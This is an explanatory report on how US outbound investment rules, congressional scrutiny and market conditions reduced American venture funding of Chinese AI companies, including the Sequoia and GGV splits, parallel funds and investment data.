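# The retreat of US venture capital from Chinese AI companies

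## What do the US rules stop an American investor from doing?

For about two decades, American venture capital firms helped fund China's technology industry, including the companies that now build its AI. They raised money at home from pension funds and university endowments, opened offices in Beijing and Shanghai, and bought early stakes in start-ups. That business has shrunk since 2023, when Washington began to restrict it. That August, President Biden ordered the Treasury Department to limit US investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025, and Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025. In October 2026 Treasury proposed a much stricter replacement, which was still open for comment in early December 2026.

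### How American money reached Chinese start-ups

A venture fund pools investors' money for a fixed period, often about ten years. The firm that runs it, the general partner, picks the start-ups, often takes seats on their boards and decides when to sell. Nearly all the money comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, endowments, insurers and rich families. They commit a sum at the start, pay it in over several years when the general partner asks for it, and have no vote on individual deals. The general partner and limited partners can be from different countries. For example, a general partner in Beijing can invest the savings of American teachers, and one in California can invest money from the Gulf.

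Funds that invest in China raise money in either US dollars or Chinese yuan, also called renminbi (RMB). Dollar funds raise it mostly from foreign limited partners, not all of them American, and usually have their legal base offshore, often in the Cayman Islands. RMB funds raise it mostly from companies, state bodies and wealthy individuals in China. Some managers run both kinds.

China barred or capped foreign ownership in much of its internet and telecoms sector, and its currency controls made it awkward to move investors' money in and out. Start-ups that wanted dollars therefore usually set up a holding company in the Cayman Islands and sold shares in it to foreign funds. American funds that invested in Chinese AI companies have often owned shares in a Cayman company of this kind. The holding company controlled the business in China through a local subsidiary and, where the law ruled out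 foreign shareholders, through contracts that gave it the profits and the power to direct management. It could later list in New York or Hong Kong, where the funds could sell their shares for dollars.

The usual baseline for US investment before the retreat is a February 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which drew on the investment database Crunchbase. Between 2015 and 2021, 167 US investors took part in 401 of the 2,299 investment deals in Chinese AI companies, or 17 percent. The deals they joined raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the $110 billion total.

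The second figure is an upper limit on the American contribution, and probably well above the actual amount. If a US firm puts $5 million into a $100 million round, the count includes all $100 million. Winston & Strawn's *Congress Ramps Up Investigations of U.S. Venture Capital Firms* (2023) explains that the data record who took part in a round but not how much each investor put in. GGV Capital, the most active US firm on CSET's list, joined 43 rounds, but the study could not determine how much it invested. (In July 2023, a House committee wrote to GGV and three other firms demanding details of their Chinese investments.) The gap between 17 and 37 percent suggests that Americans tended to join the larger rounds, though most of the money in Chinese AI was Chinese even then.

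### Working through a deal under the 2025 rule

The rule now in force is the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), published that November. Its rationale concerns the money itself and, equally, the prestige, management help, and introductions to talent and later investors that come with it. The rule therefore focuses on the kind of private stakes that venture firms buy. It divides covered deals into prohibited transactions, which US persons may not make, and notifiable transactions, which they may make but must report to Treasury within 30 days of completion.

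An investor checking a deal first needs to establish whether it is a "US person". The term covers American citizens and green-card holders wherever they live, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A Chinese citizen with a green card who works for a fund in Shanghai is a US person, even if her employer is not.

Under the rules, a company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, principal place of business or incorporation in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. It also counts if Chinese persons, including the state, hold at least half of its equity, its votes or the voting power of its board. The principal place of business is where management runs the company, so a start-up registered in the Cayman Islands still counts if it is run from any of these places. The rules also cover any company, wherever it is registered, that has a stake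 in a Chinese developer, or contractual power over it, if that developer accounts for more than half of the company's own revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses.

The rule applies to a Chinese company only if the company does something on the rule's list. For AI, that depends on the system's intended use and the amount of computation used to train it.

| What the Chinese company develops | Treatment of the deal |
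|---|---|
| An AI system designed only for, or that the company intends for, military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited |
| An AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited |
| An AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| An AI system designed for those military or surveillance uses among others | Notifiable |
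| An AI system the company intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notifiable |
| Any other AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notifiable |
| AI systems that meet none of these tests | Neither |

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or fragment of one) in the training data. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²² operations, which is below every threshold. With 30 billion parameters, the same data requires 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so an investor in the developer must file a notice. With 300 billion, it requires 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the investment is prohibited. One such model is enough to prohibit investment in the whole company, whatever else it makes. If the company is on certain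 US government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, a deal that would otherwise need only a notice is also prohibited.

Few start-ups publish their training compute, so the investor has to ask. The U.S. Department of the Treasury judges investors on what they knew or could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", and it treats evasive answers from the start-up as a warning sign. Investors also have little room to avoid the rules by changing the form of the deal. The rules cover shares, convertible notes, joint ventures, and loans that carry a share of profits or a right to appoint directors. Converting a note into shares can count as a second transaction.

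### Foreign funds with an American connection

The rule affects venture firms most through its provisions on funds outside the United States. A controlled foreign entity is a non-US company or fund with a US parent. The parent can be anyone with more than half the votes, a fund's general partner or its investment adviser. An American firm that manages a Cayman or Chinese fund is therefore its parent even if all the fund's money came from others. The parent must report the fund's notifiable deals as though it had made them itself, and must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent prohibited ones. In judging those steps, Treasury considers measures such as compliance agreements, staff training and audits, and whether the parent used any governance rights it had.

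The rules also bar a US citizen or green-card holder with a senior position at a foreign fund from directing or approving a deal that would be prohibited for an American. If the fund pursues such a deal, that person must recuse themselves fully, which means they can't take part in the decision, make a recommendation, work on the documents or negotiate with the start-up. Under the 2025 rule, this restriction covers only prohibited deals. The same person may lead a notifiable investment by a fund that has no US parent, and nobody has to notify Treasury.

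The rule therefore allows a fund to invest in any Chinese AI company if the fund has no US parent and no Americans decide on deals that are prohibited for US investors. Its American limited partners may still face restrictions.

The rule applies to a US limited partner in a non-US fund if the partner knew, when it joined, that the fund would probably invest in Chinese AI, chips or quantum technology, and the fund then makes a covered deal. The partner can avoid this by keeping its total commitment to the fund at $2 million or less, or by obtaining a binding promise that the fund will not use its capital for such deals. Large pension funds and endowments commit much more than $2 million, so they need the promise. The fund's manager must then either forgo the deals or keep American money out of them, which some managers do through parallel funds.

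The rules exempt publicly traded shares, on any exchange and in any currency, as long as the buyer gets no more than ordinary minority rights. In December 2025 Treasury widened this exemption slightly. Americans may now agree to buy shares before an initial public offering if the shares are trading by the time they acquire them, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026). The law firm says this appears to let Americans act as cornerstone investors, the large buyers who commit before a listing. This matters somewhat because Chinese AI companies are now listing in Hong Kong.

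The rule also exempts capital commitments that became binding before 2 January 2025, so an investor can still pay in the money when it is called. Investors do not have to sell stakes they bought before that date, because Treasury can force a sale only when a prohibited deal was made afterwards. However, buying more shares in a company already in the portfolio counts as a new transaction, so a firm that backed a start-up in 2021 may be barred from investing more even though it can keep its stake.

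### A $92,478 investment and a $200,000 fine

The first penalty under Treasury's outbound investment rules was for failing to report a legal deal. On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, LLC, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center, put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI and robotics. Amidi had to file a notice within 30 days, by 19 May, and did not. Treasury fined it $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) dates the penalty to July 2026 and the announcement to 7 October.

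Amidi was fined more than twice the value of the investment for a missing form. The legal maximum is the greater of twice the deal's value, here $184,956, and a fixed sum that rises with inflation. *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025) puts that fixed sum at $377,700 for 2025, so the fine was a little over half of that year's maximum.

The 2025 rule sets no minimum size for a direct investment, so even the smallest deal by a US firm's Chinese arm can create a liability in America that bears no relation to the amount invested. Someone at the parent has to learn of every deal within weeks, and know enough about the start-up's products and training runs to classify it. Treasury found this transaction through its own monitoring, so a firm cannot count on a small deal in Shanghai going unnoticed. The case shows that Treasury enforces the duty to report a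 subsidiary's deals, though one case is little guide to how severe later fines will be. A firm that gives up control of its Chinese arm no longer has that duty.

Few investors have filed notices. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), its October 2026 proposal, reports approximately 100 in about 21 months, for AI and chips combined. That is about 57 a year, compared with the 318 a year Treasury had planned for in 2024. The notices came from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals.

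The U.S. Department of the Treasury deliberately made its forecast high. Data from the research firm PitchBook showed 180 US investors making about 318 deals in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology from 2021 to 2023, an average of 106 a year. Treasury tripled that average to allow for deals the data missed. The notices seem few even compared with the original average, but the two figures cover different sets of deals. PitchBook's sectors include companies that fall below every threshold in the rule, while the notices leave out prohibited deals that investors dropped and deals, like Amidi's, that nobody reported.

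### What the 2026 proposal would change

The programme began as an emergency measure under a presidential order. President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act gave the programme a statutory basis and required Treasury to write new regulations (Cleary Gottlieb, *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime*, 2026). It also added more technologies and more countries, including Russia and Iran. Treasury published draft regulations on 22 October 2026.

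The draft would remove the compute thresholds and the notifiable tier for AI in the table above. It would instead prohibit investment in a Chinese company that develops any AI system, or "super intelligence system" in the administration's new term, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to the speed of the technology's development, which has made it hard to identify an advanced model by any single benchmark. The research firm reads the new definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. On that reading, Americans would be barred from investing in Noematrix, which they may currently do if they report the investment.

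The draft also widens the test of which companies count as Chinese. The 2025 rule already covers a company whose management the Chinese state can direct by contract or other means. The proposal would extend that "control or direction" test to any Chinese person, including private citizens. For example, a start-up might be registered and headquartered in Singapore, with a founder who is a Chinese citizen and owns 30 percent but runs it under an agreement with the other shareholders. The new test would probably cover that company, although the 2025 ownership tests do not. Rhodium Group adds that a company's principal place of business would include where it carries on its main activities, regardless of its formal headquarters. Rhodium traces this to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore and took American money.

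The change would also affect American partners at foreign funds. They would have to notify Treasury personally of any notifiable deal they direct, which they do not have to do today. In AI, the ban would have a greater effect. A partner who now recuses themselves from the occasional deal involving a military supplier or a very large model would have to do so for every Chinese AI investment the fund makes, so a partner who specializes in AI would have very little work left.

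The proposed ban would also restrict limited partners whose funds have promised to keep their money out of prohibited deals. Today, a fund can keep that promise to an American endowment and still invest the endowment's money in a small Chinese AI company that trains modest models for civilian customers. Under the proposed ban, the same promise would exclude all Chinese AI developers. The new rules would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

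The comment period closes on 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The U.S. Department of the Treasury could still narrow the AI ban before then. The 2025 thresholds and exceptions apply until a new rule takes effect. Treasury proposes to keep applying the old regulations to conduct that took place under them, so a firm that failed to report a deal in 2025 would still be liable after they are replaced.

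## How did US venture firms separate from their Chinese arms?

Under the 2025 rule, an American firm that controls a Chinese fund is responsible for that fund's deals. Two of the best-known US investors in China, Sequoia Capital and GGV Capital, had already decided in 2023 to give up that control. Each split its partnership by region, and the people who ran its Chinese investments continued to do so under a new name.

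### Sequoia becomes three firms

Sequoia opened in California in 1972 and entered China in 2005, with Neil Shen running its business there. By 2023 Sequoia Capital China had backed more than 1,200 companies, and it raised about $9 billion for four funds in 2022, according to Quartz. Hirsch (2023), in *Venture Capital Giant Sequoia Spins Off China and India Units*, put the Chinese arm's assets at $56 billion, slightly more than the $53 billion that Sequoia managed in the United States and Europe. Its most famous holding was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

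Sequoia's American, Chinese and Indian businesses had always chosen their own investments, according to *Launching Peak XV Partners* (2023) by Singh, who headed the Indian business. But the Chinese and American businesses shared profits, contacts and some back-office work, according to *The CCP's Investors* (2024), a report on five US venture firms by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The committee understood that roughly a fifth of the carry (the managers' share of the profits) on each deal went to the top of the Sequoia group. A compliance office in California checked every deal against US law.

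On 6 June 2023 the heads of Sequoia's three businesses told their limited partners that they would become separate firms by 31 March 2024. The American and European business kept the Sequoia name, and the one in India and Southeast Asia became Peak XV Partners. The Chinese business took the English name HongShan, from the Chinese name it already used, which means "redwood". The businesses already made investment decisions separately, but they had to divide the brand, back office, profit sharing and central compliance checks. They finished on 31 December 2023, three months early, according to a Sequoia spokesperson in Reuters' *US lawmakers accuse VC firms of funding Chinese military-linked firms* (2024).

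The letter to limited partners gave commercial reasons for the split. The three leaders wrote that central services had become "more of a hindrance than an advantage" (Burroughs, 2023, *Sequoia shifts to independent partnerships, separate brands*). They also complained that the shared brand confused the market and that companies backed by different arms were coming into conflict. Sequoia's managing partner, Roelof Botha, told Hirsch that the firm had weighed its central model over the years and that the issue had come to a head in the previous couple of months. According to Quartz, all three leaders told Forbes that geopolitical tensions had not triggered the split.

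The Indian spin-off gives the commercial explanation some support, since Washington was not planning to restrict investment in India, but that explanation accounts less well for the timing. Sequoia had shared its brand in China for 18 years, and separating meant giving up a share of the profits from its larger foreign business. At the time, the Biden administration was drafting its limits on AI investment, and members of Congress were attacking TikTok, whose parent company had Shen on its board. The two explanations also overlap, because new American limits would have made central compliance more expensive, which is part of what makes a global firm complex to run.

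### The American money that stayed with HongShan

The split did not require any American limited partner to leave. The House Select Committee on the CCP understood that Americans made up 60 to 70 percent of Sequoia Capital China's limited partners for most of its history. The proportion had fallen to about half by 2023, but the committee found that US investors were still the firm's largest single source of capital.

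Some large institutions stayed invested in HongShan, Sequoia Capital's former China unit. In July 2024, *Sequoia Capital's former China unit raises new $2.5bn start-up fund* named CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund, and the Canada Pension Plan among the investors still in the firm's dollar fund. HongShan invested that year in Zhipu and Moonshot AI, two leading Chinese developers of language models. It also manages yuan funds, including the new $2.5 billion one, so it is unclear whether pension money paid for either stake.

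Sequoia's American partners kept a financial interest too. When the firm announced the split, The Information reported that they and Sequoia's institutional investors would still profit from older Chinese stakes such as ByteDance. This is consistent with the committee's understanding that the firms would stop sharing carry, even on existing funds, because US-based staff had also invested in the Chinese funds and Sequoia's American business held its own ByteDance shares.

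Some investors in the older funds may since have had a chance to cash out. HongShan raised a $3 billion continuation fund in 2026, according to Caproasia's *China $55 Billion Venture Capital & Private Equity Firm HongShan Capital Group* (2026). A continuation fund buys holdings from a manager's older funds, and the original investors can usually take cash or keep their stake.

Sequoia Capital China was already making fewer deals before the split, falling from 177 in the year to mid-2022 to 62 in the following year, by Quartz's count. Two years after the split was announced, Yang and Osawa found in *Neil Shen's HongShan Is Slow to Deploy Its $9 Billion Capital* that the firm was still slow to invest the money it had raised in 2022 and was looking for deals outside China.

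### GGV divides a shared fund

GGV was a smaller firm, with about $9.2 billion under management, but its American and Chinese businesses were more closely joined. Most of its peers raised separate dollar funds for China, while GGV invested there from global pools, the latest of which raised $2.52 billion in 2021, according to AVCJ's *GGV to spin off Asia operation*. A limited partner who wanted GGV's Silicon Valley deals therefore got its Chinese deals as well.

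On 18 July 2023 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) wrote to GGV, noting that the firm topped CSET's list of US investors in Chinese AI. According to AVCJ, China accounted for 38 percent of GGV's AI deals worldwide from 2015 to 2021. The committee asked for the name of every Chinese AI, chip and quantum company that GGV had backed, the amount invested in each, and any advice GGV had given them. It also asked whether anyone at the firm had raised concerns about human rights or national security, and gave GGV two weeks to answer.

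President Biden signed his order on outbound investment three weeks after the letter. On 21 September GGV announced that it would split in two, saying that the "operating environment has become highly complex". *Another top Silicon Valley investor is splitting off its China business* reports that the firm declined to comment on whether the order or wider tensions had played a part.

The Star's *GGV Asia eyes expansion into private credit after split with US* links the decision directly to the congressional inquiry, but the inquiry was probably not the only cause. In February 2023, five months before the letter, a regulatory filing showed that GGV planned separate American and Asian vehicles for Discovery, one of its investment strategies, while keeping its flagship fund whole. GGV also told the committee that it had begun to change its approach to China in 2018. The firm was already moving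 towards a partial split, which the letter and the order may have made complete.

GGV Capital says its two businesses separated on 29 March 2024. Notable Capital, in Silicon Valley, invests in the United States, Israel, Europe and Latin America, so an American endowment can now back it without investing in China. Granite Asia, in Singapore, covers China, India, Japan, Australia and Southeast Asia. Jenny Lee, who opened GGV's first Chinese office in 2005, leads Granite Asia with Jixun Foo.

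GGV's yuan funds already had their own brand, Jiyuan Capital, and a managing partner, Eric Xu. AVCJ reported that the firm had always managed them independently. But according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, one of GGV's managing partners had overseen the yuan funds, and at least two other partners had worked for both the yuan and the dollar funds. *US Venture Firm GGV Capital to Split Off China Business* (Dou, 2023) reports that after GGV announced the split, Jiyuan's team in Shanghai said it would focus more on local investment and make decisions faster.

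Granite Asia has since tried to expand beyond venture capital. At its launch, Granite Asia (2024) reported that its two leaders had a combined portfolio of $5 billion and announced plans to expand into other kinds of investment. One is private credit, in which funds lend directly to companies instead of buying shares in them. In spring 2024, people familiar with the firm's plans told Bloomberg that it might hire a credit team later that year and would probably wait at least one or two years before raising another venture fund, The Star reported.

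In *Capital for Asia, rooted in Asia* (Gordon, 2024), Lee explained the appeal of credit. Many Asian family businesses are passing to a second or third generation that needs capital but may not want to sell outright, and a loan lets these owners get to know an outside investor first. She also expected the world economy to break into regional clusters, and said a "one-fund-fits-all model" would no longer work. In 2018, GGV had described itself as "one fund" across the United States and China.

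### Five firms before a House committee

The committee published its findings on 8 February 2024. Besides GGV and Sequoia, it had examined GSR Ventures, Walden International and Qualcomm Ventures, the chip designer's investment arm. The five firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese technology companies. In its announcement, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) said that over $1.9 billion went to AI companies that it tied to human rights abuses, surveillance or the Chinese military. About $1.2 billion more went to chip companies, whether or not they had such ties.

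ByteDance accounts for about $1.4 billion of the AI figure, nearly three-quarters of it. The remaining half a billion dollars went to 25 companies. Several, including Megvii and SenseTime, made facial-recognition software, while others included a genomics company and two space companies. The committee listed developers of generative AI separately and found only $32 million for them. Sequoia Capital China had invested $30 million of that in Moonshot, starting in March 2023. The AI figure therefore does not show how much these firms had invested in language models. It is also cumulative, with some investments dating from the early 2000s.

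Some of the money was not American, because the committee counted deals by yuan funds as well as dollar funds. It included both because they often shared general partners, contacts and a name. Sequoia told the committee that Sequoia Capital China's yuan funds had no US limited partners. The chip figure is also imprecise because Walden, which accounts for most of it, reported most of its investments as ranges. Walden's total could be anywhere between $0.8 billion and $2.2 billion. However, the committee looked at only five firms, and GSR withheld the exact sums for some deals, saying that Chinese data rules forbade disclosure. The committee believed that its figures greatly understated the full American investment.

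The committee's report did not accuse any firm of breaking the law, according to ABS News Service's *American Firms Invested $1 Billion in Chinese Chips, Lawmakers Find* (2024). GGV sent a list of corrections and said that it had complied with all applicable laws and was trying to sell its stakes in three of the companies discussed. Sequoia said it had always had procedures for complying with US law. Qualcomm said its investments were less than 2 percent of the total, which is consistent with the roughly $34 million shown in the committee's tables. GSR declined to comment, and Walden did not respond. Several firms had told the committee that they invested during a long period of optimism, when Washington encouraged business with China. Mike Gallagher, the committee's Republican chairman, conceded this, calling the bet on China's integration into the world economy "logical" but a failure.

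The inquiry also showed how hard it had become to run one firm in both the US and China, because a single partnership could not satisfy both governments. One firm told the House Select Committee on the CCP that Beijing was "actively pressuring" venture firms not to cooperate. Another said its staff in China were "scared to death" of supplying even basic information about its funds.

Selling stakes in individual companies was also difficult. GGV invested between $15 million and $20 million in Megvii starting in February 2019, eight months before the US government blacklisted the company, and later struggled to find buyers for its shares. Qualcomm Ventures had sold its stake in SenseTime by November 2022, about three years after SenseTime was first blacklisted. The next month, Qualcomm Ventures invested $4 million in another Chinese company, Aplux, so it was selling particular holdings rather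 than leaving China.

Like Treasury, the committee considered advice and contacts as important as money. Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on the board of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, from 2001 to 2018, and for part of that time he also ran an American chip-design software company. GGV's American partners introduced Chinese founders to people in Silicon Valley. The committee expected the Sequoia and GGV splits to reduce such help but doubted they would stop American money, since limited partners could keep investing in HongShan. It also warned that a split might put some of that money outside the coming rules.

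The Chinese arm of BlueRun Ventures, another Silicon Valley firm, also changed its name, becoming Lanchi Ventures in September 2023 to distinguish itself from the American firm. It has since raised dollars and yuan for AI and other advanced technology, including dollars from some US investors, according to KrASIA's *Lanchi Ventures raises new fund for AI and deep tech investments*.

### Parallel funds

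A Chinese manager who wants American money can also put US investors in a separate fund without splitting the firm. Bloomberg Law's *China Venture Capital Boosting Parallel Funds for US Investors* (April 2026) reported that at least two managers known for backing leading AI companies had recently raised parallel funds. One was ZhenFund, an early-stage investor that had backed Manus. It set up one vehicle for US investors and another for everyone else, so that the Americans could invest in China while avoiding the sectors that US rules restrict.

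Suppose a manager raises $100 million this way, with $40 million from American endowments in the first vehicle and $60 million from other investors in the second. When the manager invests $10 million in a snack brand, the vehicles split the cost in proportion, so the endowments pay $4 million and the other investors pay $6 million. When the manager invests $10 million in an AI company that Americans are not allowed to fund, the second vehicle pays the full amount and owns the whole stake, so the endowments receive none of the gain.

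The AI company gets the same $10 million either way. If the fund's terms let the American vehicle pay for more than its proportional share of permitted deals, the whole portfolio could match that of a single fund. For example, if the manager wanted to put $50 million into AI and $50 million into other companies, the second vehicle could pay for all the AI deals and put its remaining $10 million into the other companies, while the American vehicle invested its $40 million in those other companies. No American money would go to an AI company, but the American investment would free other investors' money for AI deals.

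A parallel fund would not have solved Sequoia's or GGV's problem, because an American general partner that ran both funds would still be responsible for their deals. A split removes that responsibility from the American firm, but each American limited partner must still deal with the restrictions on its own investment. A Chinese firm that has split from its American parent can also offer its American investors a separate parallel fund.

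GGV's split went further than Sequoia's because it ended both a shared partnership and a pool of money that automatically reached China. The effect of either split on advice and contacts is the hardest to measure, because former partners no longer share an office or profits but can still call each other about a start-up.

| | Sequoia's split | GGV's split | Parallel fund under a Chinese manager |
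|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The American firm gives up its role in the Chinese business | The American partners give up their role in Chinese deals | No change, since the manager is already independent |
| Money | American limited partners can stay in HongShan's funds | New American money reaches China only if an investor chooses Granite Asia | American money stays but does not pay for restricted deals |
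| Advice and contacts | Shared services end, though personal ties may last | The shared partnership ends, though personal ties may last | No change |

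## How much US money has left, and did the rules drive it out?

By a rough calculation, the value of Chinese AI deals involving foreign investors fell by more than four-fifths between 2021 and 2023. It has since recovered. US investment is harder to measure, because the most detailed figures on AI deals group all foreign investors together and the US-only figures cover many other industries. Most of the fall came before the 2025 rule took effect, so the rule cannot have caused it, though the expectation of a rule may have contributed.

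### Foreign investors in Chinese AI deals

*Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, by Tng and George (2026) of the research firm PitchBook, measures nondomestic participation as the share of Chinese AI venture deal value that comes from deals with at least one investor from outside China. Multiplying that share by the total value of all Chinese AI venture deals gives a rough dollar value for the deals with foreign investors.

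| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese AI deals | $23.3 billion | $7.8 billion | $10.5 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Share with a foreign investor | about 9–10% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 21.6% |
| Value of those deals | $2.1–2.3 billion | $290 million | $750 million | $2.0 billion |

The 2021 column is approximate because 9–10 percent is PitchBook's figure for the peak between 2018 and 2021, not for 2021 alone. Foreign investors' share of the market then fell, and the market itself shrank. If they had kept a 9.5 percent share in 2023, the value of their deals would still have dropped to about $740 million, a third of the 2021 level.

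The 2026 figure comes from very few deals, although it looks like a full recovery in under four months. Foreign investors took part in about eight of the 286 deals up to 12 April, or 2.9 percent. Moonshot AI raised $700 million in a single round that January, and three rounds of that size would account for the $2 billion.

None of these amounts measures American money alone, because "nondomestic" investors include Saudi and Singaporean funds as well as American ones. Tng and George refer to "deals involving nondomestic investors", which suggests that they count the full value of each round, as CSET does, and so overstate foreign money. But the totals may also miss some foreign money, because a company that moves its headquarters to Singapore may no longer be counted as Chinese.

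The series is also hard to reconcile with the CSET study, in which deals with American investors alone made up 37 percent of the value. The two studies use different databases and may define an AI company differently. PitchBook may also treat the Chinese arm of an American firm as a domestic investor, whereas CSET put GGV at the top of its list of American investors. If so, PitchBook's figures left out much of the American money from the start, and the firm splits of 2023 and 2024 would hardly affect them. But if PitchBook counted those arms as foreign until they separated, part of the decline comes from reclassifying them as domestic.

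### What the US-only figures add

American venture investment in China had already collapsed once before 2021. Park's *Last Year, US Venture Investment in China Plummeted to One-Quarter* reports that it fell from a peak of $17.4 billion in 2018 to less than $4 billion in 2019, during the first Trump administration's trade war, based on a count by Rhodium Group and the National Committee on US-China Relations. The total value of Chinese AI deals also fell that year, from $17.9 billion to $10.6 billion by PitchBook's count, then more than doubled by 2021.

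S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) covers later years and all industries. The total value of rounds that US venture firms joined fell from $8.26 billion in 2022 to $3.93 billion in 2023, and the number of rounds fell from 216 to 116. In the first quarter of 2024 there were 21 rounds, worth $280 million. These figures are for whole rounds, so they can't be compared directly with the Rhodium count.

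One deal also inflates the 2023 total. The apparel company Nanjing Xiyin raised $2 billion that year from a group that included General Atlantic, Tiger Global and HongShan. Large deals also distort a broader series from S&P Global (2024), which includes private equity. In that series, quarterly American investment passed $1 billion only once after 2022, reaching $5.42 billion in the second quarter of 2023. Nearly all of that came from the Xiyin round and Bain Capital's $3.16 billion purchase of a data-centre operator.

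By early 2025, US investors provided less than 2 percent of the money going into Chinese technology start-ups, according to Dealroom data in China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025). Start-ups raised $6.9 billion that quarter, so less than $140 million came from US investors. PitchBook's 7.1 percent foreign share for AI in 2025 covers a longer period and a narrower sector, but the gap may mean that many of the foreign investors who returned that year were not American.

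### Dollar funds

New commitments to funds reflect changes in what limited partners want sooner than deals do, because a fund can spend years investing the money it has raised. Investors committed $26.9 billion to China-focused dollar funds in 2022, $12.9 billion in 2023 and $2.7 billion in 2024, according to provisional figures in ION Analytics' *Asia private equity fundraising hits 12-year low in 2024*. Sequoia Capital China raised $9 billion, about a third of the 2022 total if all of it was counted in that year. These figures cover both private equity and venture capital in every industry, and they include investors from outside the US.

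Estimates of dollar fundraising differ. Bain & Company put it at about $4 billion in 2025, down 2 percent, according to an AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin's *China Private Equity Enters Consolidation Phase as Fundraising Crunch Persists* (2026). That implies roughly $4.1 billion in 2024, about 50 percent more than the ION figure. Bain covers Greater China, which may explain some of the difference. Bain's own announcement, *Greater China private equity market continues to recover in 2025* (2026), gives no total but confirms that dollar fundraising "stayed low" while yuan funds grew.

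S&P Global's *Tariff concerns, exit outlook dampen mainland China private equity fundraising* (2025) gives a much higher figure for 2024, $24.88 billion, from the data firm Preqin. That figure covers all funds focused on mainland China, so it probably includes yuan funds. Preqin then recorded only $350 million from nine funds in the first half of 2025. The sources show that fundraising was very weak by 2024 or 2025, but they differ on whether it was still falling.

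Foreign funds usually buy shares in offshore holding companies, so the proportion of deals that use these structures is another clue to how much foreign money remains. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, reviewed the roughly 250 private investments it helped complete in 2025 (汉坤, 2026). Offshore structures fell from 47.6 percent of its deals in 2019 to 26.4 percent in 2024, then rose to 33.5 percent in 2025, the first year of the US rule. In 2025, 34 percent of its deals were in dollars. However, one law firm's clients may not be typical, and a tenth of the companies in its 2025 deals operated mainly in the United States, which may account for some of the increase.

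### Which causes came first?

The slump started in China in 2021, when Beijing fined large internet companies and opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. Dollar funds had usually turned their shares into cash through American listings, which have been difficult since then. The self-driving company WeRide did list on Nasdaq in October 2024, but raised only $120 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion.

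The value of exits from Chinese AI companies, through listings and sales, fell from $75.1 billion in 2021 to $15.3 billion in 2022 and $8.3 billion in 2023, by Tng and George's count. Limited partners who get no cash back from their old funds have less to put into new ones. Total investment in Chinese AI nearly halved in 2022, to $12.1 billion, the year before President Biden's order.

Chinese investors also pulled back. Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) reports that start-ups in all industries had raised only $26 billion by September 2024, more than 82 percent below the 2021 peak, and that yuan funds had cut their investment along with foreign investors. US rules do not stop a Chinese company from investing its yuan, so they are a poor explanation for that part of the collapse. PitchBook's analysts blamed both China's struggling economy and tension with Washington in Fortune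 (2025).

Higher interest rates may also have contributed to the decline, and Preqin's *Greater China VC mega deals driven by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists them alongside geopolitics. Because higher rates should have hurt fundraising across Asia, the rest of the region can serve as a rough comparison. Excluding China's dollar funds, ION Analytics' totals for Asia fell from $84.4 billion in 2022 to $55.9 billion in 2023 and $35.0 billion in 2024. That is a 59 percent drop over two years, compared with 90 percent for China's dollar funds.

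The gap was also much wider in the second year. In 2023 fundraising fell by 52 percent for China and 34 percent elsewhere in the region, and in 2024 it fell by 79 percent and 37 percent. So a large part of the decline was regional, but something specific to China got worse after Biden's order and before the rule took effect. That timing fits expected restrictions, but it also fits the weak economy and the lack of exits, and their effects can't be separated using the fundraising totals. Few managers tried to raise a China fund in 2024.

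The clearest sign that politics mattered came in June 2023, the week Sequoia announced its split. The Information reported that the University of Chicago, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and other large American endowments and foundations had told Chinese fund managers and others that they were halting investments in China. Chinese venture firms and people who help them raise money said US public pension funds had also largely pulled back.

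Biden would not sign his order for another two months, and no outbound rule yet stopped these institutions from investing. But a limited partner such as an endowment has to decide at the start whether to join a ten-year fund, so it has to consider the laws that might apply over those ten years. A venture firm can judge whether each deal is legal when it comes up. Expected rules could therefore stop new commitments well before they stopped deals.

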